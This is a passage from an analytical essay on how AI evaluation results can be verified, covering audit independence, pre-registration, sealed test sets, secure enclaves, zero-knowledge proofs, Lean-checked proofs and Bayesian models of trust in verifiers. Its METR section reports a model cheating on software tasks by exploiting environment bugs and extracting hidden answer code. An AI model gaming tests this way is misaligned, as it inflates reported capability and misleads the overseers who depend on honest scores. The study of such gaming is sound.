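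Closeness to a company can also make an auditor better at the job. It may take a long time to understand how a large company's systems fit together, and a newcomer would miss things that an experienced auditor would spot. Besley and colleagues make a similar point about health research, arguing that refusing all industry money would prevent a good deal of sound and useful work. However, Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before.

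Few of the critics want to abandon audits. The German Marshall Fund welcomes them in principle. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, think that companies' internal audits easily become "safety-washing" and that industry-led audits lack credibility, but they see external audits with credible standards as an improvement. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want the government to require audits by professionals under official supervision.

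The disagreement is over what a weak check replaces. Even a narrow re-run adds something to the developer's word alone, provided that readers know how narrow it was. But a weak check does harm if legislators drop a law requiring stronger audits because voluntary ones seem to be working. Kalkar and colleagues fear something like this from the voluntary accord between the leading AI companies and the Trump administration, which they think could devalue independent verification.

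One good test of the critics' view that verification doesn't deserve trust would be to have two sets of verifiers examine the same models, one working on the developers' terms and the other chosen and paid by somebody else. If both found serious problems about equally often, the charge that developer-controlled checks are too soft would lose much of its force. Raji and colleagues cite a randomised trial that made a similar comparison with environmental auditors. The critics' case would also be weaker if verifiers regularly reported that a developer had not shown them enough to reach a conclusion. Kalkar and colleagues want this to be an accepted outcome, so that a company can't pass by withholding evidence.

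Even a harsh report may not be enough. In 2020, auditors whom Facebook had commissioned to examine its civil rights record published 89 pages of severe criticism, calling some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". The German Marshall Fund accepts that the auditors showed the necessary independence, but still uses the case to illustrate the limits of auditing, because nothing obliged Facebook to act on their findings. That complaint is fair, but it concerns enforcement rather than capture of the auditors by the company. No report could change the mind of a critic who takes every favourable one as proof of capture and dismisses every unfavourable one as being for show.

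## The view that results should be checkable without trusting the evaluator

Some people would rather avoid the argument about auditors by having the developer of model M publish evidence for its 98% refusal rate that anyone could check, either themselves or by computer. It then wouldn't matter who ran the test or who paid for it.

Anyone can confirm that 17 × 23 = 391 without knowing who did the calculation. An evaluation result is harder to check this way because the developer keeps the model secret, the questions lose much of their value once they are public, and the score depends on many earlier decisions. Different methods address different parts of this problem, but each still requires readers to trust someone on some point.

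### Fixing the plan before the test

In pre-registration, the evaluator writes down the test plan, lodges it with a registry that stamps the date, runs the test, and publishes the result next to the plan. The plan protects readers only if it leaves few decisions for later. For an AI evaluation, it would have to fix:

- the exact version of the model
- the questions, or a rule for drawing them, and the wording of the prompts
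- the harness, including the tools the model can use and any limit on the length of its replies
- how many attempts the model gets at each question, and whether the first, best or average attempt counts
- the budget of time, money and computing power
- how the evaluator will score responses, and how it will detect and score cheating
- the grounds for excluding a response, such as a server failure
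- the threshold for passing, if there is one
- a promise to publish the result, whatever it is, by a given date

Any of these can change a score, as the length limit did in Verma's school mathematics test. An evaluator who leaves them unspecified can choose between results without making any up.

Suppose a developer tries ten configurations of its harness on tests of 500 questions and reports the best score. If all ten have a true score of 72%, each measured score has a standard error of about 2 points, which is roughly how far it will typically fall from the true score by chance. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the developer will report about 75% on average, which is 3 points too high. With a hundred configurations, the overstatement would be about 5 points.

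The calculation assumes that the ten errors are independent. If the developer uses the same 500 questions every time, an easy set raises all ten scores together, and picking the best inflates the result less. A re-run wouldn't easily expose the inflation. If a verifier tested the winning configuration on 500 fresh questions, the score would fall by 3 points on average. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the verifier could reasonably attribute the drop to chance.

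The choice of scoring rule can have a much larger effect than this. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

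| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The first and last rows describe the same test, so an evaluator could have published only the first to make the model look weak, or only the last to make it look powerful. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gives readers some assurance that METR didn't choose the 11.3-hour figure after seeing the alternatives.

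A fixed rule doesn't make 11.3 hours correct, though. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The estimate also depended on how well METR detected the cheating, so a plan has to cover detection as well as scoring. Readers learned more from all three figures than they would have from the standard one alone, so an evaluator with a registered rule should still publish the results under the other rules.

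The terms of access can also prevent an evaluator from promising in advance to publish whatever it finds. METR, for example, acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

Researchers have pre-registered at least one large AI study. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a set of tasks. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The researchers registered the trial before it started, and filed a detailed analysis plan after it began but before they knew which results came from which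 group.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. Hong and colleagues also analysed each task separately, and repeated the analysis for the 128 people who had attended nearly all the sessions. In that group, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would occur by chance about one time in forty.

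Hong and colleagues named their main outcome in advance, so readers can see that the result on growing cells was one of several secondary comparisons, any of which might have come out well by chance. Without that commitment, the team could have made its headline that AI helps beginners grow cells. They also labelled as "post-hoc" a later analysis that pooled all the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may still have helped modestly, since so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

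A registry's date stamp proves that a plan existed on a certain day, but it can't rule out that someone had already run the test. The developer of M could measure its refusal rate privately, find that it was 98%, and then register a plan with a pass mark of 95%. Readers also have to trust the evaluator to carry out the test as planned. Registration covers a study's planning and open data covers its reporting, but mistakes, bias and fraud can enter in between. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) call this the "transparency gap" in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*.

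### A test that opponents designed together

Kekecs and colleagues tried to resolve a contentious dispute in psychology over whether people can sense future events. In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem reported evidence that they can. In his first experiment, participants guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer picked the curtain only after they had guessed. They were right 53.07% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Sceptics blamed biased methods and selective publication, while believers pointed to several successful replications. New replications did little to settle the dispute, because each side could dismiss unwelcome results by suspecting bias that nobody could prove or rule out.

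For the Transparent Psi Project, Kekecs and colleagues designed a replication with help from a panel of 15 researchers who favoured Bem's interpretation and 14 who opposed it. After two rounds of review, the panel agreed, by criteria set beforehand, that the protocol was of high quality and secure against questionable research practices.

The team also made it hard to break the protocol unnoticed. Software sent each participant's data straight to a public website that kept every earlier version of the file, so outsiders could watch the results arrive and nobody could secretly change them. Experimenters practised on pilot sessions, followed checklists, kept logs and filmed trial sessions to document how they ran the procedure. Outside auditors monitored the project, and the experimenters filled in a questionnaire about their belief in the paranormal.

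Participants guessed correctly 49.89% of the time, so the project did not replicate Bem's finding. A believer who had approved the protocol would have little reason to complain that sceptics had rigged it. She could still keep her belief, since Kekecs and colleagues accept that no single replication can settle a question about a whole body of research.

This was a psychology experiment, and AI developers may be less willing to let their critics help design a test. If they were willing, the developer of M and its harshest critics could agree on the 500 requests, the scorer and the pass mark before anyone ran the model. This would directly address the suspicion that the developer had picked easy requests. Readers would then have to trust the panel, and in particular believe that its critics shared their doubts.

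Live public data would be harder to provide in AI evaluation, because developers can train their models on test questions once they are public, and some dangerous requests should not be public at all, especially with the model's answers. AI evaluators therefore need ways to let outsiders check material they can't see.

### Sealing the questions

One way to make results checkable is to publish a hash of the test. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and there is no practical way to recover the file from the string or to find another file that gives the same string.

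To seal the test of M, the evaluator would put the 500 requests in a file, add a long random value, and publish a hash of the two together before running the test. Afterwards, it would release both, and anyone could quickly recompute the hash. If the hashes match, the evaluator did not swap any requests after seeing M's replies.

The random value keeps people from guessing what was sealed. If an evaluator sealed a score instead of a file, a test of 500 requests would have only 501 possible scores. Without the random value, anyone could hash all 501 and see which one matched.

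An evaluator can still cheat by publishing ten hashes for ten sets of requests and later revealing only the set on which M did best. Preventing this requires a registry of hashes and a rule that the evaluator must reveal every set it has hashed. Even then, readers learn only that the file hasn't changed. The requests in it might be far too easy, or the developer might have seen them months earlier.

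Publishing a test's questions also spoils it for later use, since developers can then train on them. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) suggest that a company could publish the hash of a private test without ever releasing the questions. Outsiders could then confirm that each new model was given the same test as the last, although South and colleagues accept that a score on questions outsiders haven't seen means nothing by itself.

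Alternatively, a third party can withhold a set of questions from the developer, as the research group Epoch AI has done with some of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. A high score is then unlikely to come from training on the answers. But if the third party tests the model through the developer's servers, the developer receives every question and has to promise not to keep them. Readers also have to trust the third party not to leak the questions, so its funding and its ties to the developer matter as much as any other verifier's.

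### Running the test in sealed hardware

Testing is harder when the developer won't hand over the model's weights, because a rival could copy them, and the auditor won't hand over the questions, because the developer could train on them. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose putting the weights and the questions into a secure enclave, a walled-off part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the machine's owner can't read.

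1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and on the code that runs and scores the test.
2. The enclave starts up from software that anyone can inspect. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which software is running, and both sides check the signature.
3. The developer sends in the model, and the auditor sends in the questions and code. Both encrypt their files so that only the enclave can open them.
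4. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score. It also signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the questions and the code, and publishes the record in a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the software compares the model's hash with the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signed record that the same model produced it.

This would answer two of the doubts about M's 98%. Readers would know that the score actually came from the test, and customers would know that they were using the model that was tested.

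The number could still be wrong. If the scorer mistakes harmful replies for refusals, the chip will sign an inflated score. The developer might also have trained the model on similar requests beforehand. The prototype Schnabl and colleagues built could hold only a compressed model. An attestation can prove that the compressed version came from the full one, but not that the two refuse the same requests.

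The prototype was also slow and expensive, even with a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave, and $0.12 on the graphics processors that normally run AI models. The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the normal method and about a hundred times slower. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but its price table shows that this figure compares ordinary processors with graphics processors and leaves out the cost of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on graphics processors with built-in enclaves. In 2025, however, these enclaves could not run a model across several processors, which the largest models require.

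Readers then have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, instead of the evaluator. If Amazon's signing key leaks, or someone finds a flaw in the chip, the attestations could be false, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the test on hardware from several makers would let readers choose which maker to trust. But each extra enclave holds another copy of the weights and the questions, and a breach of any one could leak them.

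### Proving the score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware maker. It is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the secret is M's weights, and the statement is that a model with those weights gave certain answers.

In the system South and colleagues built, the developer translates the model into a fixed list of arithmetic operations and publishes a hash of its weights. It then runs the test as usual, records each question and answer, and computes a proof that the weights behind the hash produced each answer. Anyone can check the proofs with a small public file and calculate the score. If a customer later suspects that the developer has switched to a cheaper model, she can challenge it to prove that a reply she received came from the same weights.

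The proofs are quick to check but take a lot of computing to produce. South and colleagues tested their system on a language model with only 250,000 parameters. One proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to produce and 2.69 seconds to check. A language model writes one token at a time, and every token needs its own proof. Five hundred replies of 100 tokens each would therefore need 50,000 proofs, which would take more than four years if the developer computed them one after another. Llama 3.1 8B, itself small by current standards, has about 32,000 times as many parameters as the model they tested.

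The developer could run the proofs in parallel. A more specialised system might also be much faster, since these 2024 figures come from a general tool that accepts almost any model. Still, South and colleagues said the proofs required too much computation to be used on frontier models for the time being, and a year later Schnabl and colleagues described the technique as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

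Even a proof that took little computation would cover only the calculation. The developer could train a model on the test questions and then produce a valid proof that it answers them all correctly. South and colleagues themselves say that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation it covers. For the calculation itself, readers would have to trust the cryptography and the people who wrote the software, and most couldn't check either.

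### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Mathematical evaluations should suit this view better than any other kind of AI evaluation, because a computer can check a proof completely. In the programming language Lean, a person or an AI can write a mathematical statement and its proof so precisely that a program can verify every step, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

A prominent test of this idea came in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that an unreleased AI system had solved a famous problem about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time, and the system concluded that it can. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version, which another of its models, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 hours to write and verify. The Next Web's *OpenAI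 publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argued that a Lean proof "removes the need to take the company's word for the mathematics". According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, despite the controversy around it.

A Lean check establishes only that a formal statement follows from Lean's basic rules and the definitions in the file. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the author claims, which is easy to get wrong. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The statement that a − b is never negative is therefore true for Lean's natural numbers but false in ordinary arithmetic. OpenAI says that its proof establishes "statement C" of the official problem. Because a proof of a slightly easier statement would also pass the check, somebody has to compare the Lean version of statement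 C with the official one, including the definitions of the fluid and of the force that acts on it.

Lean still saves a great deal of work, since reading a statement and its definitions takes far less time than checking a long proof. But a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the paper published with it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that, in Lemma 8.6, the paper claims a stronger result than the code proves. The code therefore can't show that the paper's argument works.

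The mismatch may not matter much for the main result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who wants to understand why fluids can break down will read the paper, which no computer has checked.

OpenAI published much more mathematics on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. For the others, readers had to rely on the written arguments, some of which soon turned out to be wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI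 withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised 14 more to fix problems including faulty proofs and missing citations.

The release was also an evaluation result, since OpenAI was reporting what its model could do. OpenAI said the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Lean can't check either claim, because a correct proof doesn't show how much computing power or human help went into finding it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat the single-agent claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results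 on major math problems*. The company had not published its prompts, although its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended doing so.

Selective reporting also affects the two kinds of claim differently. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in the summer and said each had cost less than $2,000, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. In October the company gave a total of about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each group of results answers one problem, the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. The failures don't make any of the proofs less valid, but they matter a lot to anyone judging how good the model is at mathematics. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems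 too, so that readers can see what was difficult for the model.

Most AI evaluations can't use a proof assistant. Nobody knows how to write "M reliably refuses dangerous requests" as a formal statement, because people disagree about what is dangerous and what counts as a refusal.

### Who can do the checking

One objection is that most people can't perform these checks. A customer deciding whether to buy M is unlikely to verify an enclave's signature or read a Lean file, so she has to trust somebody who can. O'Neill required that the audience have evidence it can assess, and most audiences can't assess the output of a hash function.

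Even specialists can struggle to understand the work they would need to check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Readers also misjudge who has checked a result. Engadget described the October results as confirmed by OpenAI's advisory group, but according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, the group stressed that its involvement did not validate them.

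Supporters can reply that a few capable people are enough if anyone is allowed to look. Hansen's team didn't need OpenAI's permission to compare the paper with the code, and other specialists can read the same files to see whether the team is right. A reader therefore only has to believe that someone would have found a serious flaw and spoken up, without having to trust any particular expert. If ten experts worked independently and each had a 20% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 89%. Experiments on open data have begun to test whether this reassures people who can't check for themselves.

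The reply depends on people checking the results. Ten experts may study a solution to a famous problem, but perhaps none will study the four-hundredth manuscript in a release of 722, and readers can't tell whether nobody has objected because the paper is sound or because nobody has read it. Developers can also prevent outsiders from checking. In late October, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the committee releases the proof, everyone else has to trust OpenAI and the committee.

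Safety tests would often be in a similar position even with the best technology. Anyone with the right skills could verify the enclave's signature on M's 98% result, but only the auditor and the regulator would have seen the 500 requests. A reader who suspects the requests were too easy would have to ask those two and decide whether to believe them.

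## Whether it is reasonable to reject a confirmed result

Someone who can't see the 500 requests behind M's 98% has to decide how much to trust the people who can. If a second party confirms the result and she still rejects it, she may be stubborn, or she may have noticed that the second party has the same reasons as the first to please the developer. A small probability model can help tell these cases apart.

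### What one favourable report is worth

Suppose a reader thinks the claim that M reliably refuses dangerous requests is 50% likely to be true, and that the evaluator is 50% likely to be partial. An impartial tester reports favourably 90% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is false, since honest tests sometimes go wrong. A partial tester always reports favourably. These numbers are invented to show how the answers change with the assumptions.

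Suppose the evaluator reports favourably. If the claim is true, the chance of a favourable report was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. If it is false, the chance was 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The reader began by giving the claim a 50% chance, so her belief in it rises to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.55), or 63%.

The report is about 1.7 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false (0.95 divided by 0.55), and this number is its likelihood ratio. The same report from a tester she knew to be impartial would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and would bring her confidence in the claim to 90%.

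The report also raises her suspicion that the evaluator is partial from 50% to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or 67%. A partial evaluator was certain to report favourably, while an impartial one had only an even chance of doing so, given how unsure she was about M.

### Three verifiers who agree

Now a verifier also reports favourably. Assume for the moment that impartial testers make their mistakes independently of one another.

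If the reader knows that the verifier is impartial, the chance of both reports is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 if the claim is true and 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 if it is false. Her belief in the claim rises to 0.855 ÷ (0.855 + 0.055), or 94%.

If the verifier is as suspect as the evaluator, but for unrelated reasons, the chances are 0.95² = 0.9025 and 0.55² = 0.3025, and her belief rises to 75%.

The verifier might instead be partial exactly when the evaluator is, perhaps because both depend on the developer for their next contract. Then there is a 50% chance that both would support the claim whether or not it was true. The chance of two supporting reports is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 = 0.905 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 = 0.505 if it is false, so her belief in the claim reaches only 64%.

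The table adds a second reader, a sceptic who began by thinking the claim 10% likely.

| After a favourable report from | Undecided reader: belief in claim | Undecided reader: suspicion of evaluator | Sceptic: belief in claim | Sceptic: suspicion of evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator alone | 63% | 67% | 16.1% | 85% |
| A verifier known to be impartial | 94% | 55% | 63% | 67% |
| A verifier suspect for unrelated reasons | 75% | 62% | 25% | 81% |
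| A verifier partial exactly when the evaluator is | 64% | 71% | 16.6% | 92% |

The sceptic changes her mind a great deal when someone she knows to be impartial confirms the result, and she also becomes somewhat less suspicious of the evaluator. If the person confirming it has the same motives as the evaluator, her belief in the result changes by half a percentage point and she becomes more convinced that both testers are partial. She is following the same rule that takes the undecided reader to 94% in the best case, so this small change is not a sign of obstinacy.

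The last row is so weak because the reader's two doubts are connected. After one favourable report, the evaluator has a 91% chance of being partial if the claim is false, but only 53% if it is true. A second favourable report is therefore very likely even if the claim is false. A reader who ignored this connection and reran the original calculation with 63% for the claim and 67% for partiality would get 70%, which gives the second report too much credit.

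More confirmations of this kind don't help. After a third, the undecided reader is back at 63%, and after ten she is down to 57%. Impartial testers would occasionally mistakenly report against a true claim, so a long run of agreement begins to suggest that these testers always agree.

The best-case figure of 94% is also too high for an ordinary re-run, because it assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. A re-run on the same 500 requests would be affected by any fault in them too. If an impartial verifier repeated every mistake an impartial evaluator would have made, the two favourable reports would raise the reader's confidence to 90%, the same as one report from a tester she knew to be impartial. The verifier can add the other four points only by writing new requests or finding some other way to avoid the evaluator's mistakes.

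### Fear of carelessness and fear of bias

The last row depends on what the reader thinks a bad tester does. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) compares ways of confirming a hypothesis with instruments that may be faulty. One can repeat a measurement, measure something else the hypothesis predicts, find theoretical reasons to trust the instrument, or calibrate it. These correspond fairly well, respectively, to a re-run, a replication, an inquiry into the verifier's ties, and a trial of the verifier on a case with a known answer.

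In their model, an unreliable source gives answers at random, which reasonably describes a careless tester but not one who wants to please the developer. Suppose the reader's 50% suspicion is that the evaluator is careless and its reports are no better than coin tosses. One favourable report then raises her confidence in the result from 50% to 70%. A second, from a verifier who is careless exactly when the evaluator is, raises it to 80%. Her suspicion falls from 50% to 38%, because two coin tosses would both come up favourable only a quarter of the time. Agreement between similar testers can therefore reassure someone who fears carelessness, but it does very little for someone who fears bias.

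Hartmann and Bovens (2001) found that a hypothesis can gain more support from one instrument used repeatedly than from several independent ones. Suppose a tester has a 25% chance of being perfectly reliable, and otherwise reports favourably 20% of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two favourable reports from the same tester raise an undecided reader's confidence in the hypothesis from 50% to 90%, while one each from two such testers raises it to 88%. An unreliable tester would seldom report favourably twice, so the second favourable report is good evidence that the tester is reliable.

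This can't happen in their model if an unreliable tester reports favourably at least half the time, as one would expect of a tester with a motive to please. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaced the random sources with systematically biased ones and found that varied evidence was once again better. But Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, show that the general rule that varied evidence is better can fail whatever the chance that the sources are unreliable.

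Most real cases fall between complete independence and complete dependence. When physicists checked a report of neutrinos travelling faster than light, the second group used a different detector but the same beam from CERN, so they could find a fault in the first detector but not in the beam. A verifier who writes new requests for M but reaches the model through the developer's servers is in much the same position. If the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the verifier's motives are tied to the evaluator's and a 50% chance that they are unrelated, a confirmation brings her confidence in the result to 69%.

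### Publishing one check out of five

A developer can make a confirmation weaker evidence without influencing any verifier. Suppose it commissions five checks from impartial verifiers, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes only a favourable one. If the claim is false, the chance that all five report against it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the developer gets at least one favourable report 41% of the time. If the claim is true, the developer is almost certain to get one. The likelihood ratio of the published report is therefore about 1 ÷ 0.41, or 2.4, instead of 9.

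A reader who was 63% confident in the result after the evaluator's report would become 81% confident instead of 94%. If the developer could commission twenty checks, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, and the published report would provide almost no evidence. Yet the verifier who wrote it would have done honest work, and a reader who investigated that verifier's independence would find nothing wrong.

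The missing reports can matter far more than the published one. If the claim is false and the developer has a favourable report to show, then four times out of five that report is the only favourable one the developer received. One favourable report and four unfavourable ones together count against the claim by 729 to 1.

An honest developer can gain a lot from a rule that makes it publish every report. If it publishes four favourable reports and one unfavourable one, and readers know that there were only five, the reports together support the claim by 729 to 1. If it hid the unfavourable report, readers would wonder how many others it had hidden, and the developer would be worse off. But readers can give the developer this credit only if they can find out how many checks it commissioned, which is one reason publication rights in a verifier's contract matter.

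### Bad news from a paid verifier

An unfavourable report from a suspect verifier deserves more weight than a favourable one. In the model, a partial tester never reports unfavourably, so one unfavourable report proves that the verifier is impartial and counts at full strength, 9 to 1 against the claim. If the reasons for suspecting the verifier are unrelated to the reasons for suspecting the evaluator, the undecided reader's belief in the claim falls from 63% to 16%, and her suspicion of the evaluator rises from 67% to 85%.

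If the verifier was partial exactly when the evaluator was, an unfavourable report from the verifier shows that neither was partial. The reader now has two honest testers who disagree, so she goes back to 50%.

In practice, a verifier that wants to please its client might still criticise it occasionally to look respectable. If a biased verifier does this one time in twenty, whatever the truth, an unfavourable report lowers an undecided reader's suspicion of bias from 50% to 9%, not to zero. The criticism also has to be unwelcome to the client to count as evidence of impartiality. A paid verifier who faults the layout of a system card has shown very little impartiality, whereas the auditors who condemned Facebook's civil rights decisions in 2020 were plainly making a criticism their client didn't want.

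A verifier's finding is stronger evidence when it goes against the verifier's interests. If a campaign group has spent years attacking the developer, its report that M is dangerous is weak evidence, but a report from the same group that M is safe would be strong evidence. This is a good argument for asking a developer's critics to check its favourable results, if they are competent to do so.

### Why fair-minded readers can move apart

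Suppose the developer's evaluator reports that M is safe and the campaign group reports that it isn't. Before reading the reports, Ann thinks M is 60% likely to be safe. She thinks the evaluator is 10% likely to be biased towards calling M safe, and the campaign group is 90% likely to be biased towards calling it unsafe. Ben thinks M is 40% likely to be safe, and he puts the chance of bias at 90% for the evaluator and 10% for the campaign group. After reading both reports, Ann thinks M is 87% likely to be safe, and Ben thinks it is 13% likely.

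Neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Their views of M moved further apart because they trust different sources. If they had agreed about the testers, their views would have moved in the same direction or not at all, even though they started out different.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when two people with opposing beliefs can reasonably both become more confident after seeing the same evidence. They note that many psychologists had treated this pattern, called polarisation, as plainly irrational. In one of their examples, two spectators of an unfinished chess game agree that White is ahead, but one thinks Smith is playing White and the other thinks Jones is, so they disagree about who is the stronger player. In general, people can reasonably move apart when they disagree about some further factor, such as a tester's bias, that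 affects what the evidence means.

Jern and colleagues applied this to a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. Both sides became more confident in their views. Suppose a supporter believes that researchers tend to find what their profession already believes, and that the profession disagrees with her. She then has a reason to dismiss the unwelcome study as biased and keep the welcome one. With Jern and colleagues' illustrative probabilities, a supporter's confidence that the death penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%, while an opponent's falls from 20% to 12%.

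Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that people may reasonably think less of a study that contradicts what they already believe. They objected that people then used the discounted evidence to strengthen that same belief. Jern and colleagues reply that this isn't always an error, since one correct calculation can lead someone both to discount the study and to hold the belief more strongly. They argue that the experiment's results can't rule out this reasoning, but don't claim that the participants used it.

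Jern and colleagues also tested the idea on 417 people, who judged which class of invented disease a patient had after seeing two contradictory test results. In one version, the background figures made one result much more likely to be a fluke, so the correct response was to become more confident in the original diagnosis. When asked which result was more likely to be accurate, 43% of people became more confident, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support", which seems fair, because many people didn't follow the theory.

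Readers can also disagree about whether a group of testers is independent. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* (Young, Madsen and de-Wit, 2024) gives the example of three sources who each rely on a newspaper with a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all three are mistaken is 20% if they read the same paper, but 0.8% if they read different papers that err independently.

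Their model adds shared reliability to Bovens and Hartmann's model. In simulations, the less plausible a group's claim was initially, the more the reader concluded that the group's members depended on one another. The sceptic in the table reasons the same way when her suspicion rises from 85% to 92%.

Young and colleagues then showed 351 British participants six commentators' opinions about whether a politician was guilty of misconduct. Three commentators thought so and three didn't. The commentators on one side had similar backgrounds, politics and sources of information, while those on the other side differed from one another in these respects. Participants' beliefs moved towards the view of the more varied group, so people who disagreed about which group was more varied would have moved in opposite directions.

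*Belief polarization can be caused by disagreements over source independence* (Young, Madsen and De-Wit, 2025) reports later surveys in which party supporters in Britain and the United States saw their own side as more independent-minded than the other, by more than four-fifths of a standard deviation in both countries. Both sides can't be right, so a reader can reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because she overestimates how independent-minded the people she agrees with are.

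Filtering information by its source could be bad for a whole population. In a mathematical model described in Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026), people who do this quickly split into two camps that disagree about almost everything, including unrelated subjects.

People may also give too little weight to independence. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked 465 people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire. One expert reported arson, and participants could choose a second expert who had read the first report or one who hadn't. Most preferred the expert who hadn't, but when shown a report from each, they gave the two about the same weight. This may be because every participant saw both second reports and had to imagine having seen only one. If the pattern holds for AI evaluations, people will ask for an independent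 verifier but give its result about the same weight as one from a verifier who had seen the evaluator's answer.

### Telling a reasonable doubter from a motivated one

A reasonable person can reject a confirmed result, so the rejection alone doesn't show bad motives. But some people demand more evidence only when they dislike the answer, and they can look the same as reasonable doubters to an observer. Asking what else a doubter is committed to helps tell them apart.

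It matters whether the sceptic named an acceptable verifier before the result came out. Suppose she now gives the claim a 16% chance of being true, and agreed in advance that a university team had only a 5% chance of being partial. If the team reports favourably, she can reasonably raise that 5% to 19%, because the result surprised her. Her belief in the claim should still rise from 16% to a little over half. If she dismisses the team altogether, she needs to point to something she has learned about it other than its result.

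A doubter may be unable to name a verifier she would trust because every qualified team depends on the developer for access to the model, so failing to name one doesn't necessarily mean she is being evasive. But she should be able to describe an arrangement that would satisfy her, as the believers and sceptics did when they approved the protocol for the Transparent Psi Project.

One can also ask whether a doubter would accept an unfavourable finding from the same verifier. If she thinks the verifier wants to please the developer, she has good reason to take its criticism more seriously than its praise, so treating the two differently doesn't show that she is being unreasonable. But if she thinks the verifier is incompetent, it is inconsistent for her to cite its report when it supports her view.

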